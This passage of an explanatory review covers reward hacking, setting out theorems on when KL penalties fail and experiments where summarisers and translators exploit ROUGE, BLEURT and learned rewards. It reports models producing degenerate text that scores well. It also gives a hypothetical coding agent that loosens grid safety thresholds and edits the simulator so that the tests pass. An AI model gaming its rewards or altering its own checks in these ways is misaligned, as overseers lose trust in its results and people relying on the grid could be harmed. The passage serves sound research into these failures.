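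The gap is far wider for language models. If each token carries about one bit of uncertainty, a particular 100-token answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. An error of 13 on that answer adds about 10⁻²⁹ to the average error, which is too little for any test set to detect. The same arithmetic applies to a fixed metric validated against human ratings of sampled outputs.

One response is to distrust scores where data are thin. According to *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), Zhu and colleagues showed in 2023 that a policy trained on a plain Bradley-Terry fit can fail even when the fit converges to the right answer with enough data. Training on a pessimistic version of the fit succeeds if the comparisons cover the relevant outputs. The 2026 paper also proves a bound on how much divergence a given quantity of preference data can support.

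A policy can have high regret, falling far short of the best policy, and still be useful rather than harmful. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose measuring against two other reference points, the value of deploying no AI system and the value of a very simple course of events that has no connection to what people want. A robot that knocks over a vase falls slightly below the no-deployment value, which is bad but not catastrophic. Performance becomes catastrophic as it approaches the value of the unconnected course of events, because by then the system has undone most of what earlier human effort achieved.

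### When a KL penalty fails

Whether the KL penalty protects against overrated outputs depends on how quickly large errors become rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) distinguish light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones, from heavy-tailed errors, whose probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the errors grow. They prove that with heavy-tailed error, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model and no gain in true quality.

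A policy can raise its average score while staying close to the starting model by producing an extremely overrated output on rare occasions and otherwise behaving like the starting model. If the policy does this with probability α, and the starting model does so with probability q, the KL divergence between them is roughly α log(α/q). Suppose the starting model produces outputs overrated by more than t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1. A policy that produces an output overrated by more than 1,000 one time in 100 gains at least 10 points of average score, with a KL divergence of less than 0.1. If the rare outputs are instead overrated by more than a million, one time in 100,000 is enough for the same 10 points, and the divergence falls below 0.0002. With normally distributed scores of standard deviation 1, a gain of 10 would require a divergence of at least 50.

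If quality and error are instead independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy under a KL penalty can reach any level of true quality if the developer loosens the penalty enough.

The tails of the error also matter without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues considered keeping only the outputs whose score exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of quality but have sufficiently heavier tails, raising the threshold eventually returns average quality to what it was without selection, because nearly all the top scores are due to error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, similarly found that the effect depended on the tails. Goodhart's effect was only weak for normal errors, but when the error followed a power law with a thicker tail than quality's, score and quality were negatively correlated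 among the top scores.

Independent noise can therefore make average quality rise and then fall if the noise is heavy-tailed, but it cannot push the average below its starting point. When error is unrelated to quality, a good output is at least as likely as a bad one to score above any given threshold. Average quality under Proxy B falls below its starting point because the proxy's errors occur specifically on bad outputs.

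To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts generated by a Llama 2 chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences that would get unusually high scores. Producing the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have added about 13 to the KL divergence and less than 0.03 points to the average score. This is evidence that, in those two models, rare outputs with extreme scores don't cause the failure, though the search could have missed such outputs and larger or later reward models may differ.

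The theorem's guarantee for light-tailed error also requires the error to be independent of true quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that real reward models meet this condition. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

### Correlation under the starting policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start with a proxy that correlates with true reward on the behaviour of the starting policy, which a developer can check. They define reward hacking as when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, an imperfect self-driving policy would be reward hacking only if it drove worse than the typical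 human driving it started from.

A guarantee follows from the correlation alone. Rescale proxy and quality so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the starting policy, and let r be their correlation. Then the proxy equals r times quality plus a remainder with standard deviation √(1 − r²). How far a new policy can raise the average remainder depends on how far its output distribution has moved. The relevant distance is χ², the average squared ratio of new to old probabilities under the starting policy, minus one. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average remainder is at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and so

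quality gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r

For best-of-10, √χ² is about 2.1. With proxy B the score gains 1.54 standard deviations and the deduction is 0.81, so the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.80. With A it guarantees only about 0.1, so B, the more faithful score, is safer here. For best-of-1,000, √χ² is about 22, and the deduction exceeds the gain in score for both proxies, so the formula guarantees no improvement for either. Yet A still works at that level of optimisation, while B collapses. This difference can't be predicted from correlation under the starting policy, so that correlation justifies only light optimisation.

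The choice of distance also matters. According to Kwa and colleagues, Laidlaw and colleagues showed that a KL penalty on individual actions can be ineffective and proposed penalising changes in how often the policy reaches each situation.

### How much information a safe reward needs

For a very capable system there may be no safe amount of unrestrained maximisation unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a version of this claim for rewards that depend on outcomes and not on the actions that led to them. Their main bound is

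I ≥ (1/p) × D(V ‖ v)

where I is the number of bits that the proxy carries about the true reward. V is the lowest average true reward that counts as safe, and v is approximately what the system would achieve by maximising a reward unrelated to human wishes. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. Finally, p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable system could bring about any one particular outcome.

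Suppose V is 0.5, v is 0.01 and p is one in a million. D is then about 2.3 bits, and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A person's choice between two outputs provides at most one bit, so the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released would provide less than a thirtieth of that. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic requirements to be far larger, because describing a single outcome of a complex system could take terabytes.

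These numbers are not estimates for a language model. The theorem assumes that the reward of one outcome provides no information about the reward of another, but a reward model is useful because it generalises from some outcomes to others. The researchers extend the proof to clusters of similar outcomes and argue that generalisation would probably not help enough, but they leave a fuller treatment to later work. A reward model also starts out as a language model trained on a great deal of text about what people want, and that information counts towards the total.

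This kind of failure requires a capable agent. In one example, a utility company has a coding agent maintain the software for an electricity grid and rewards it for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. An incompetent agent would do little damage, but a highly capable one could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns to reduce the number of outages, then modify the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could patch this fault once they knew of it, but they could not list every such fault in advance.

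Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can improve on the starting point, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. It holds for some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation, no matter how few bits the designer can convey, provided that the best policies available without any information are not all equally good in practice. The theorem does not show how to find that amount.

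### Fixed and learned scores under the same theorems

Most of these proofs don't depend on how the proxy was made, so they apply to a word-overlap rule as much as to a reward model. The papers by Laidlaw and colleagues and by Marklund and colleagues explicitly include both. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to rewards from AI judges and from programs that check answers. Each of these gives the same score to many different outputs, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can score the same if both end in the right answer.

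One difference between fixed metrics and learned rewards is how large their errors can get. ROUGE cannot exceed 1 and a test either passes or fails, so neither can have the unlimited errors that defeat a KL penalty. A reward model's score usually has no built-in ceiling, although a developer can impose one. But a ceiling limits only the size of the errors. If B's readings were capped at 4, its flawed outputs would still beat the best unflawed one in most samples of 1,000.

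The assumptions that fail for language models bias the theory in different directions. Several theorems cover a policy that maximises the proxy perfectly, or every possible policy, but real training stops early and explores only a small share of the possible policies. These theorems are therefore too pessimistic about a given run, though less so as optimisation improves. Marklund and colleagues also assume that the designer fixes the reward once, before the system learns about its environment, but developers can collect new comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did with their simulated robots.

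The regressional formula and the reassuring results on tails are too optimistic because they assume that errors are unrelated to quality. A reward model that overrates length or a confident tone errs on particular kinds of output, which a policy can learn to produce. All the theorems also assume a single true reward, although people often disagree about which of two answers is better.

The effect of maximising a real score would depend on how often the starting model produces overrated outputs, how bad those outputs are, and whether they score higher than the best accurately scored outputs.

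## Summarisation experiments: ROUGE against a learned reward, judged by people

Researchers have measured the effect directly for ROUGE by training summarisation models to raise their ROUGE scores and asking people to judge the summaries. Summarisation suits this test because ROUGE was already the field's standard measure and an ordinary reader can judge a summary of a news story.

### Training on ROUGE alone

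Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a neural network to summarise articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The reference summaries were the short "highlights" that the news sites published with each article. One version of the network learned only to imitate the references. A second started from the imitation model and continued with reinforcement learning, using ROUGE-L as its only reward. A third trained on a weighted sum of the two objectives.

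The researchers picked 100 test articles at random and had five crowd workers rate each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model wrote it. The table gives ROUGE on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L alone | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

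Training on ROUGE alone produced the highest ROUGE scores and by far the least readable summaries. One article was about a Formula 1 race that Jenson Button failed to start. Its reference summary included the detail that Lewis Hamilton had out-qualified his team-mate and finished ahead of him all season. The model trained on ROUGE alone wrote two good sentences, then fragments such as "Button has out-qualified" and "Lewis Hamilton has." This summary scored 50 on ROUGE-1, against 42 for the imitation model's and 44 for the mixed model's. The fragments reuse the reference's words, and ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, so a broken sentence can score as high as a whole one. The first fragment also wrongly credits Button with what Hamilton did. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

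The study didn't use a learned reward, so it can't show that one would have done better. It also doesn't show that ROUGE is useless as a reward, since the mixed model beat pure imitation on both human ratings, though only by about 0.3 points. The imitation objective in that model had much the same effect as the KL penalty in later work, keeping the text close to ordinary writing while ROUGE influenced its content.

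### Swapping the reward

ROUGE's errors tend to average out when researchers rank whole systems, but reinforcement learning uses the score of each summary. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* that ROUGE is much less reliable for individual summaries.

Böhm and colleagues measured how well ROUGE agrees with human ratings on an existing set of 2,500 summaries. The set covered 500 news articles, each with its reference summary and the outputs of four systems, two of them built by Paulus and colleagues. Five crowd workers had rated each summary. The rank correlation between ROUGE and the average rating was between 0.26 and 0.29, depending on the ROUGE variant. Böhm and colleagues called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it was among the best two of the five for its article. Only 39% of the summaries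 that counted as good by ROUGE-L met that standard.

They then trained a reward model on the same ratings. BERT, a language model whose parameters they left unchanged, turned the article and the summary into vectors. A small network learned to predict from these vectors which of two summaries people had rated higher. On summaries held back from training, the reward model's rank correlation with people's ratings was about 0.5, and 56% of the summaries it picked out were good. These held-back summaries came from the same systems as the training data, not from a policy trained to raise the score.

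To test the learned reward, Böhm and colleagues took a summariser in which one network selects sentences from the article and another rewrites them. Its designers had trained the selecting network on ROUGE. Böhm and colleagues retrained it on the learned reward, then asked three people to rate both versions' summaries of 20 articles on a scale from 1 to 3. ROUGE-L fell from 38.5 to 37.5, while the average human rating rose from 1.75 to 2.20. The retrained version's rating was higher on 15 articles and lower on 3.

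This is the cleanest comparison of the two rewards in the early work, but 20 articles is a very small sample. The researchers also changed more than the reward. They made the new version stop once its summary was 1.2 times as long as the reference, about the usual length of the original system's summaries. Some of the improvement came from less repetition. Six of the ROUGE-trained system's summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two from the system trained on the learned reward. Since the rewards trained only the network that selects sentences, neither reward could distort the wording much. Some summaries still contained false statements, such as one that credited the boxer Floyd Mayweather with a promise his opponent had made. The rewriting network, which had learned only by imitation, could introduce such errors.

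In another test, five people rated summaries of 30 articles by three systems that copied whole sentences. ROUGE-1 ranked the systems in exactly the opposite order to the raters:

| System | ROUGE-1 | Average human rating (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the learned reward | 39.6 | 2.52 |
| Refresh, trained on ROUGE | 40.0 | 2.27 |
| Sentence-selecting network from the first test, trained on ROUGE | 41.5 | 1.66 |

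These systems differ in design as well as in reward, so the table is weaker evidence than the swap. The system in the top row also received a fixed bonus of 0.5 for each of the article's first three sentences that it chose. The researchers set the size of this bonus after reading sample summaries, so a written rule supplemented the learned reward. The system with the highest ROUGE score wrote the longest summaries, and Böhm and colleagues suspected their length had raised the score.

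### Preferences over human-written summaries

Stiennon and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, with language models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and paid labellers. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the worst performers. The labellers agreed with the researchers' choices 77% of the time on one set of pairs, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

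Each model summarised Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The main measure was how often labellers preferred its summary to the one the post's author had written. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy, trained with PPO on a reward model, won 61% of these comparisons. A model ten times its size, trained only by imitation, won 43%. The policy trained on human feedback therefore did better than the examples it had started from. ROUGE can't measure this improvement, because it gives its highest score to a summary that repeats the reference's words.

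The 61% and 43% figures compare a learned reward with imitation, not with ROUGE. The imitation baseline could also have been stronger, because the thousands of hours labellers spent comparing summaries could have gone into writing better ones for a model to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would have included a model trained on such summaries, but say it was too expensive. Some of the gain may therefore come from careful human data in general rather than from the learned reward.

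ROUGE's earlier and lower peak in human preference, described above, came from best-of-n selection with up to 2,048 samples from the smaller imitation model. ROUGE had an advantage in this test because it compared each candidate with the human-written summary of the post, which the reward models didn't see. But the researchers did not train a policy on ROUGE by reinforcement learning. Best-of-2048 has a KL divergence of only 6.6 from the starting model, while the two main PPO policies reached 18 and 14. The evidence on what happens when training optimises ROUGE more strongly still comes from the older and smaller network of Paulus and colleagues.

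ROUGE agreed with labellers less often as the policy improved, but people also find it harder to choose between two summaries when both come from a better policy. The table shows how often different judges agreed with a labeller's choice between two summaries by the same 6.7-billion-parameter model.

| Judge | Imitation model's summaries | Feedback-trained policy's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 71% | 60% |
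| Larger reward model | 70% | 62% |
| ROUGE | 57% | 50% |
| Always choosing the longer summary | 57% | 56% |

The first three judges all lost between 7 and 11 points, although the 60% for a second labeller has a standard error of about 6 points. The reward model still agreed with a labeller about as often as another labeller did. ROUGE had started only 7 points above chance, so a similar loss left it no better than chance at predicting which summary people would choose, and worse than always picking the longer one.

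Poor references may account for part of ROUGE's failure on news. When Stiennon and colleagues tested their models on CNN and Daily Mail articles, labellers gave the published highlights, which served as the reference summaries, 5.54 out of 7 and the article's first three sentences 6.23. The opening sentences were about 50% longer, but they still scored slightly higher, at 5.68, after adjusting for length. The researchers examined 20 cases in which labellers strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 the highlights left out a key point, and in 10 they contained information that was not in the article. Paulus and colleagues had trained their models to match these highlights, so a better metric that used the same references would have had some of the same faults.

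### How much of the gain was length

The policies trained on human feedback wrote longer summaries than the imitation models, and a longer summary can include more of the post. Stiennon and colleagues estimated the effect of length with a logistic regression that predicted labellers' choices from the models that wrote the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the predicted preference for summaries of equal length. This adjustment lowered the feedback policies' preference rate by about 5 percentage points, which left the larger policy at about 65% against the human-written summaries. At that size, length explained about a third of the gap between the feedback-trained policy and the imitation model.

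Dismissing that third as padding would be too harsh. Labellers also scored summaries separately for coverage, accuracy and coherence, and coverage improved most. Under a limit of 48 tokens, a few more words may well be worth having. The regression can't determine how much a reader should value brevity, which is a matter of choice. It also assumes that extra length has the same effect whichever model wrote the summary.

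However, the reward model had its own bias towards length. The researchers asked labellers to improve existing summaries with small edits, then had other labellers choose between the old and new versions. When the edit made the summary longer, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 89% of the time, and people preferred it equally often. When the edit made it shorter, people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time (66% in a table in the appendix). A policy trained on this reward model would therefore be rewarded less reliably for improving a summary by shortening it. Comparing the reward model with labellers can show that it favours length more than they do, but can't reveal any bias towards length that the labellers themselves have.

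In another test, the researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The smaller reward model preferred the version with the added question about two-thirds of the time. Posts about relationships, many of them asking for advice, made up roughly two-thirds of the dataset, so the model had probably learned that good summaries tend to end with such a question. The larger model usually preferred the original summary. But when the researchers used a post's title as its summary and compared it with the same title written twice, the larger model preferred the single title only 58% of the time, against 85% for the smaller model.

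### What the overoptimised summaries looked like

The reward model whose scores became negatively correlated with labellers' choices was an earlier version with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about three-quarters as much data as the final ones. Stiennon and colleagues trained several PPO policies against it, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and published samples from the policy that had moved furthest from the starting model. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge was "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Its other summaries followed the same template, with somebody stubbornly refusing something despite a reasonable compromise, and many ended in "pls halp".

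The summaries still reflect the rough gist of each post, as the researchers note, but they are about as unreadable as the fragments from the model trained on ROUGE alone. Training on a learned reward therefore does not guarantee readable text.

As with the simulated robots, the researchers could use new human judgements to correct the learned reward. They trained the final reward models partly on comparisons that included summaries from policies optimised against the earlier version. ROUGE has no parameters that new judgements could correct. Collecting judgements takes labellers' time, which is one reason why later studies of overoptimisation replaced the labellers with a gold reward.

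### Newer models and better references

Together these studies are good evidence that a reward learned from people's judgements of summaries was a better target than ROUGE for short summaries by models of that period, at moderate optimisation pressure. None of them trained a large language model by reinforcement learning on each reward separately and had people compare the results. Work from 2025 and 2026 only partly addresses the question.

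A policy can still easily exploit a learned reward if the developer is careless. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) describes a 1.3-billion-parameter policy that quickly began getting high rewards for empty lines, random characters and incomplete word endings. Rescaling the rewards stabilised training, but progress was then slow.

ROUGE is also still used as a reward. *LexLattice* (2026) trains a summariser on the average of three ROUGE scores, but the policy can only choose whole paragraphs from the document until it reaches a word limit. This gives it little opportunity to produce fragments like those that spoiled the 2017 summaries, or to raise its score by making summaries longer.

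Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, compared the two kinds of reward by training the same 0.5-billion-parameter model on each to summarise groups of news articles. The version trained on ROUGE scored 41.4 on ROUGE-1, against 33.1 for the version trained on a general-purpose reward model, and also did better on measures of similarity in meaning and topic coverage. Most of the measures compare the output with a reference, which favours a policy trained to match references, and nobody had people compare the two versions. The reward model was also an existing one for general human preferences, not one fitted to judgements of these summaries. The result is a reason not to assume that any learned reward will suit any task, but it does not weaken the finding of Böhm and colleagues, even though the scores point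 the other way.

The strongest recent evidence for word overlap comes from a different task, general instruction-following. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on BLEU and another on an 8-billion-parameter reward model. On four benchmarks scored by another language model, the BLEU-trained copy averaged 44.6 and the reward-model copy 45.9. Two people then compared the copies' answers to 120 prompts without knowing which was which. One judged the BLEU-trained answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the second judge did so in 52.5%. These figures count ties in BLEU's favour, so they suggest that the two copies were roughly equal. Both judges were co-authors of the paper, and they agreed with each other only modestly. Training was also light, at one pass over 5,000 prompts, so the experiment doesn't show which reward would work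 better under heavier training.

The quality of the references probably explains much of the difference from the news experiments. Chang and colleagues tested this on 889 prompts from a public website where users choose between two models' answers. With five references written by language models, BLEU matched the users' choices 74.2% of the time, close to the 76.7% of the reward model used in training. With a single reference from a strong model, it matched them more than 72% of the time. With a single reference from a model of 0.5 billion parameters, it matched them 60.9% of the time, less than the 65.1% from always choosing the longer answer.

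## Translation experiments: BLEU against metrics learned from human ratings

Machine translation allows a similar comparison with far more human data. Every year the organisers of WMT, a conference that hosts the field's main competition, have people rate the output of many translation systems. Researchers trained metrics on these ratings to replace BLEU in evaluation, then tried using the metrics as rewards.

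### How BLEURT and COMET score a translation

BLEURT (2020) starts from BERT, the language model that Böhm and colleagues used for their reward model. Its developers first trained BERT on synthetic data to predict several automatic scores, including BLEU, and then fitted it to human ratings from the WMT competitions of 2017 to 2019. BLEURT takes a translation and a human-written reference and returns one number.

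COMET (2020) also reads the source sentence. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a multilingual language model with an extra output layer, trained to predict human ratings, most of which are on a scale from 0 to 100. Another version scores the translation from the source alone, without a reference. BLEURT and COMET learn from ratings of single translations, whereas a Bradley-Terry reward model learns from choices between two outputs.

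COMET is good at ranking whole systems. On data from WMT's 2023 competition, Zouhar and colleagues found that it put pairs of systems in the same order as human raters 89% of the time for English-German and 93% for English-Chinese, though only 72% for Chinese-English. It agreed with the raters much less on individual translations, with rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.30. As with ROUGE, agreement on individual outputs matters more for training.

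BLEU does worse still on individual translations. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) compared several metrics with professional-style error annotations in six language pairs. For Chinese-English, the rank correlation with the annotations was 0.28 for BLEURT, 0.27 for COMET and 0.10 for BLEU. If there were no ties, 0.28 would mean ordering 64% of pairs of translations correctly, and 0.10 would mean 55%. BLEURT did better than BLEU in all six language pairs, and COMET did better in all but English to Hausa. Most of the translations were ones that some metric had already picked as good, which makes them harder to tell apart.

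The learned metrics also fail in odd ways that BLEU does not. An empty translation shares no words with the reference, so BLEU scores it zero. In tests by Zouhar and colleagues, COMET gave empty translations average scores between 0.34 and 0.39, compared with 0.80 to 0.86 for a real system. When they replaced a system's Russian translations with its Ukrainian ones, COMET's average fell only from 0.85 to 0.80. COMET was trained mostly on genuine attempts at translation, so it had little opportunity to learn how bad these outputs are, and a policy in training may produce them.

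### Training on BLEURT and on BLEU

Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, trained copies of the same translation model, some on BLEU and others on a learned metric. Earlier researchers had reported that training on BLEU raised BLEU scores without improving translations. Shu and colleagues wanted to know whether a learned metric would do better, or whether the model would learn to produce meaningless text that scored well.

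They began with models that had learned by imitation. For each source sentence, the model proposed ten translations, and the reward picked out the best and the worst. The training loss was

loss = max(0, m − s(best) + s(worst))

where s is the model's own score for a translation and m is a margin proportional to the difference in reward. The loss is zero once the model favours the best candidate over the worst by at least the margin. One copy trained on BLEURT and another on a version of BLEU smoothed to suit single sentences. All four language pairs had English as the target.

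| Language pair | BLEU: baseline | BLEU: trained on BLEU | BLEU: trained on BLEURT | BLEURT: baseline | BLEURT: trained on BLEU | BLEURT: trained on BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German-English | 30.21 | 30.98 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.164 | 0.195 |
| Romanian-English | 34.11 | 34.47 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Russian-English | 34.20 | 35.11 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.094 | 0.155 |
| Japanese-English | 28.81 | 28.92 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.202 |

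Training on BLEURT raised BLEURT scores in all four language pairs but lowered BLEU in three of them, including a drop of eight points for Japanese-English. Training on BLEU never raised BLEU by as much as one point. Shu and colleagues suggest that BLEU gives a coarser signal than BLEURT. The ten candidates for a sentence usually differ by only a few words, and if none of those words match the reference, the candidates get the same BLEU score.

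The reported BLEURT gains are percentages, up to 80% for Russian-English. BLEURT's zero point is arbitrary, so these percentages mean little. The scores of individual baseline translations had a standard deviation of 0.48, and the largest gain in the table is about a seventh of that.

To see whether the translations had improved, the researchers hired crowd workers to compare 50 pairs of translations for each pair of models in three of the languages. Three workers judged each pair of translations, and the majority decided. Since few workers could read the source languages, they mainly compared the translations with the reference. They judged adequacy (whether the meaning is right), fluency and coverage (whether anything is missing). The table shows how often the first-named model won and lost over all three languages, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

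| Comparison | Adequacy | Fluency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-trained against baseline | 0.24 to 0.22 | 0.21 to 0.21 | 0.23 to 0.17 |
| BLEU-trained against baseline | 0.26 to 0.16 | 0.21 to 0.17 | 0.22 to 0.16 |
| BLEURT-trained against BLEU-trained | 0.27 to 0.23 | 0.23 to 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.22 |

The results are too weak to support Shu and colleagues' conclusion that the BLEURT-trained models tend to beat both the others on adequacy and coverage. With about 150 comparisons in each row, the BLEURT-trained models' lead on adequacy is about three translations over the baseline and about six over the BLEU-trained models. Chance would often produce a gap of eight. The BLEU-trained models also beat the baseline by more than the BLEURT-trained models did on adequacy, and by the same margin on coverage. A fair reading is that neither reward did visible harm and the experiment was too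 small to show which was better.

A large fall in BLEU need not mean a large fall in quality. The BLEURT-trained Japanese-English model changed about 12 words per sentence, in sentences that averaged 26, and its BLEU score fell by more than a quarter. Workers still rated its translations about as good as the baseline's, with 26% wins and 29% losses on adequacy. Of 40 translations on which BLEURT had risen sharply while BLEU had fallen, the researchers judged 25 better than the baseline's and 5 worse. In one of the better ones, the model had written "latest" where the baseline had "modern". Neither word matches the reference's "recent", but "latest" is closer in meaning.

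### A hotel review for every sentence

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, got a very different result from a newer version of BLEURT. They used minimum risk training, in which the model proposes several translations of a sentence, here 12, and training lowers

risk = Σ P(y | x) · Δ(y, reference)

where P is the model's probability for each translation y and Δ is its error according to the metric. As in the reinforcement learning update, probability moves towards translations that score well. Yan and colleagues trained models this way on BLEU, BLEURT, COMET and three other metrics, in both directions between English and German, Chinese and Finnish.

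After training on BLEURT, the English-German model produced translations that no longer depended on the source. It translated many different sentences as a passage praising a hotel's location and staff, which includes the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "helphelpful". Two versions of the passage that differ by one capital letter made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations, and many of the rest were similar. On BLEURT's scale of roughly 0 to 1, the passage scores about 0.87 when the reference is "123" and 0.90 when the reference is "a". By the time the BLEURT score peaked, 15% above its starting value, BLEU had fallen to zero.

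Yan and colleagues call such passages universal translations. They are a real instance of Proxy B's flaw, which is that it scores a kind of nonsense above honest work. Early in the same run, before the collapse, COMET and two scores from a learned metric called UniTE rose along with BLEURT, so a developer who stopped training then might have kept a useful model.

Shu and colleagues saw no collapse, possibly because they translated only into English. Yan and colleagues also found BLEURT training stable in that direction, with COMET and UniTE scores rising in all three language pairs. The failures they found occurred in translation out of English, so a developer who tested BLEURT as a reward only on English output would not have seen them.

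COMET did not collapse in any language pair. Training the English-German model on it raised COMET by 13% and BLEURT by nearly 2%, and lowered BLEU by 15%. The version of UniTE that reads only the translation and the reference didn't collapse either, so COMET's access to the source sentence, which BLEURT lacks, may not be why COMET avoided collapse. The amount of training also differed, because COMET peaked after 550 steps and BLEURT after 5,750. Nobody rated these translations, so the evidence for COMET comes from other metrics. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find a flaw that all the metrics share.

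Yan and colleagues suggest two causes for the universal translations. The first is repetition in the training data. The English-German corpus contains many hotel reviews with sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable", so the model could easily produce a review for any input. BLEURT's own training data came partly from the same corpus, which may be why it gave these translations high scores. The second cause is how a metric computes its score. BARTScore, which is not trained on human ratings, scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, and so gives higher scores to text that is easy to generate. A German-English model trained on BARTScore often wrote only "Mallorca!" repeatedly. Both explanations are plausible, but they did not test them, for instance by removing the hotel reviews and training again.

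They did test two repairs on the English-German model. One adds back the imitation loss, which penalises the model for each word of the reference that it finds improbable:

loss = λ · (metric loss) + (1 − λ) · (imitation loss)

With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, scores on the learned metrics rose and scores on the word-based ones held steady. Paulus and colleagues had used much the same remedy for ROUGE. The other remedy is to train on two metrics at once. Combining BLEURT with COMET prevented the collapse, as did combining it with BERTScore, which matches the words of the two texts by similarity of meaning. The researchers checked this by measuring how varied the translations were. The human references and the translations from both combinations measured 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences, so practically no two sentences in each set were alike. Training on BLEURT alone gave 6.58 bits, equivalent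 to about 96 different sentences in equal numbers. Combining metrics works when a text that gets an undeserved high score on one does not get one on the other. Ensembles of reward models rely on the same idea.

### Testing a metric without training on it

Researchers can also look for a metric's errors by using it to choose among translations. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding draws a sample of translations from a model, compares each with all the others, and keeps the one that is most similar to the rest on average:

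chosen translation = the h that maximises (1/n) Σ u(h, h′)

Here u is the metric, and the other samples h′ replace the reference. The name comes from decision theory, since the method picks the translation with the lowest expected loss if any of the samples might be right. Like best-of-n selection, MBR decoding changes no parameters and applies much less optimisation pressure than a long training run, so any error it exposes can occur under light pressure.

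Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, applied minimum Bayes risk decoding to COMET with 100 samples per sentence between German and English. In one source sentence, a musician called Green left his band in 1970. The translation chosen with a word-overlap metric had the right year, but the one chosen with COMET had 1980, although most of the samples were correct. They checked every apparent number error by hand. About 4.4% of numbers were wrong in the translations chosen with BLEU, 7.2% with one version of COMET and 16.6% with a later version trained on more detailed ratings. The translations chosen with COMET also had more garbled names, such as "Tebboene" for "Tebboune".

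A metric designed for proper references might be less reliable when it compares samples with other samples, so Amrhein and Sennrich ran a further test. They made small changes to good translations, such as altering one digit of a number or one letter of a noun, and scored the altered translations against two human references. Changes to ordinary nouns lowered COMET scores by 0.36 on average, changes to names by 0.12 and changes to numbers by only 0.07. Scores from BLEU and the other word-overlap metric fell more for changed numbers and names than for changed nouns.

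On this kind of error, the fixed metric was the safer target. BLEU counts a wrong year, such as "1980", as a word that doesn't match, while COMET compares representations of meaning in which two years may look almost the same. Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET with about 61,000 extra examples containing deliberate errors in numbers and names. This reduced the mistakes, but the translations chosen with BLEU still had more accurate numbers in both directions. A fault in a learned metric can be harder to correct than to find, even when developers can generate examples of it at will.

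COMET and BLEURT's weakness on numbers doesn't make them worse targets overall. Amrhein and Sennrich cite a 2022 human evaluation by Freitag and colleagues in which MBR decoding with BLEURT clearly beat MBR decoding with word-overlap metrics. This is more direct evidence for the learned metric than anything in the training experiments, though MBR decoding puts only light optimization pressure on the metric.

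### Why a second metric is not enough

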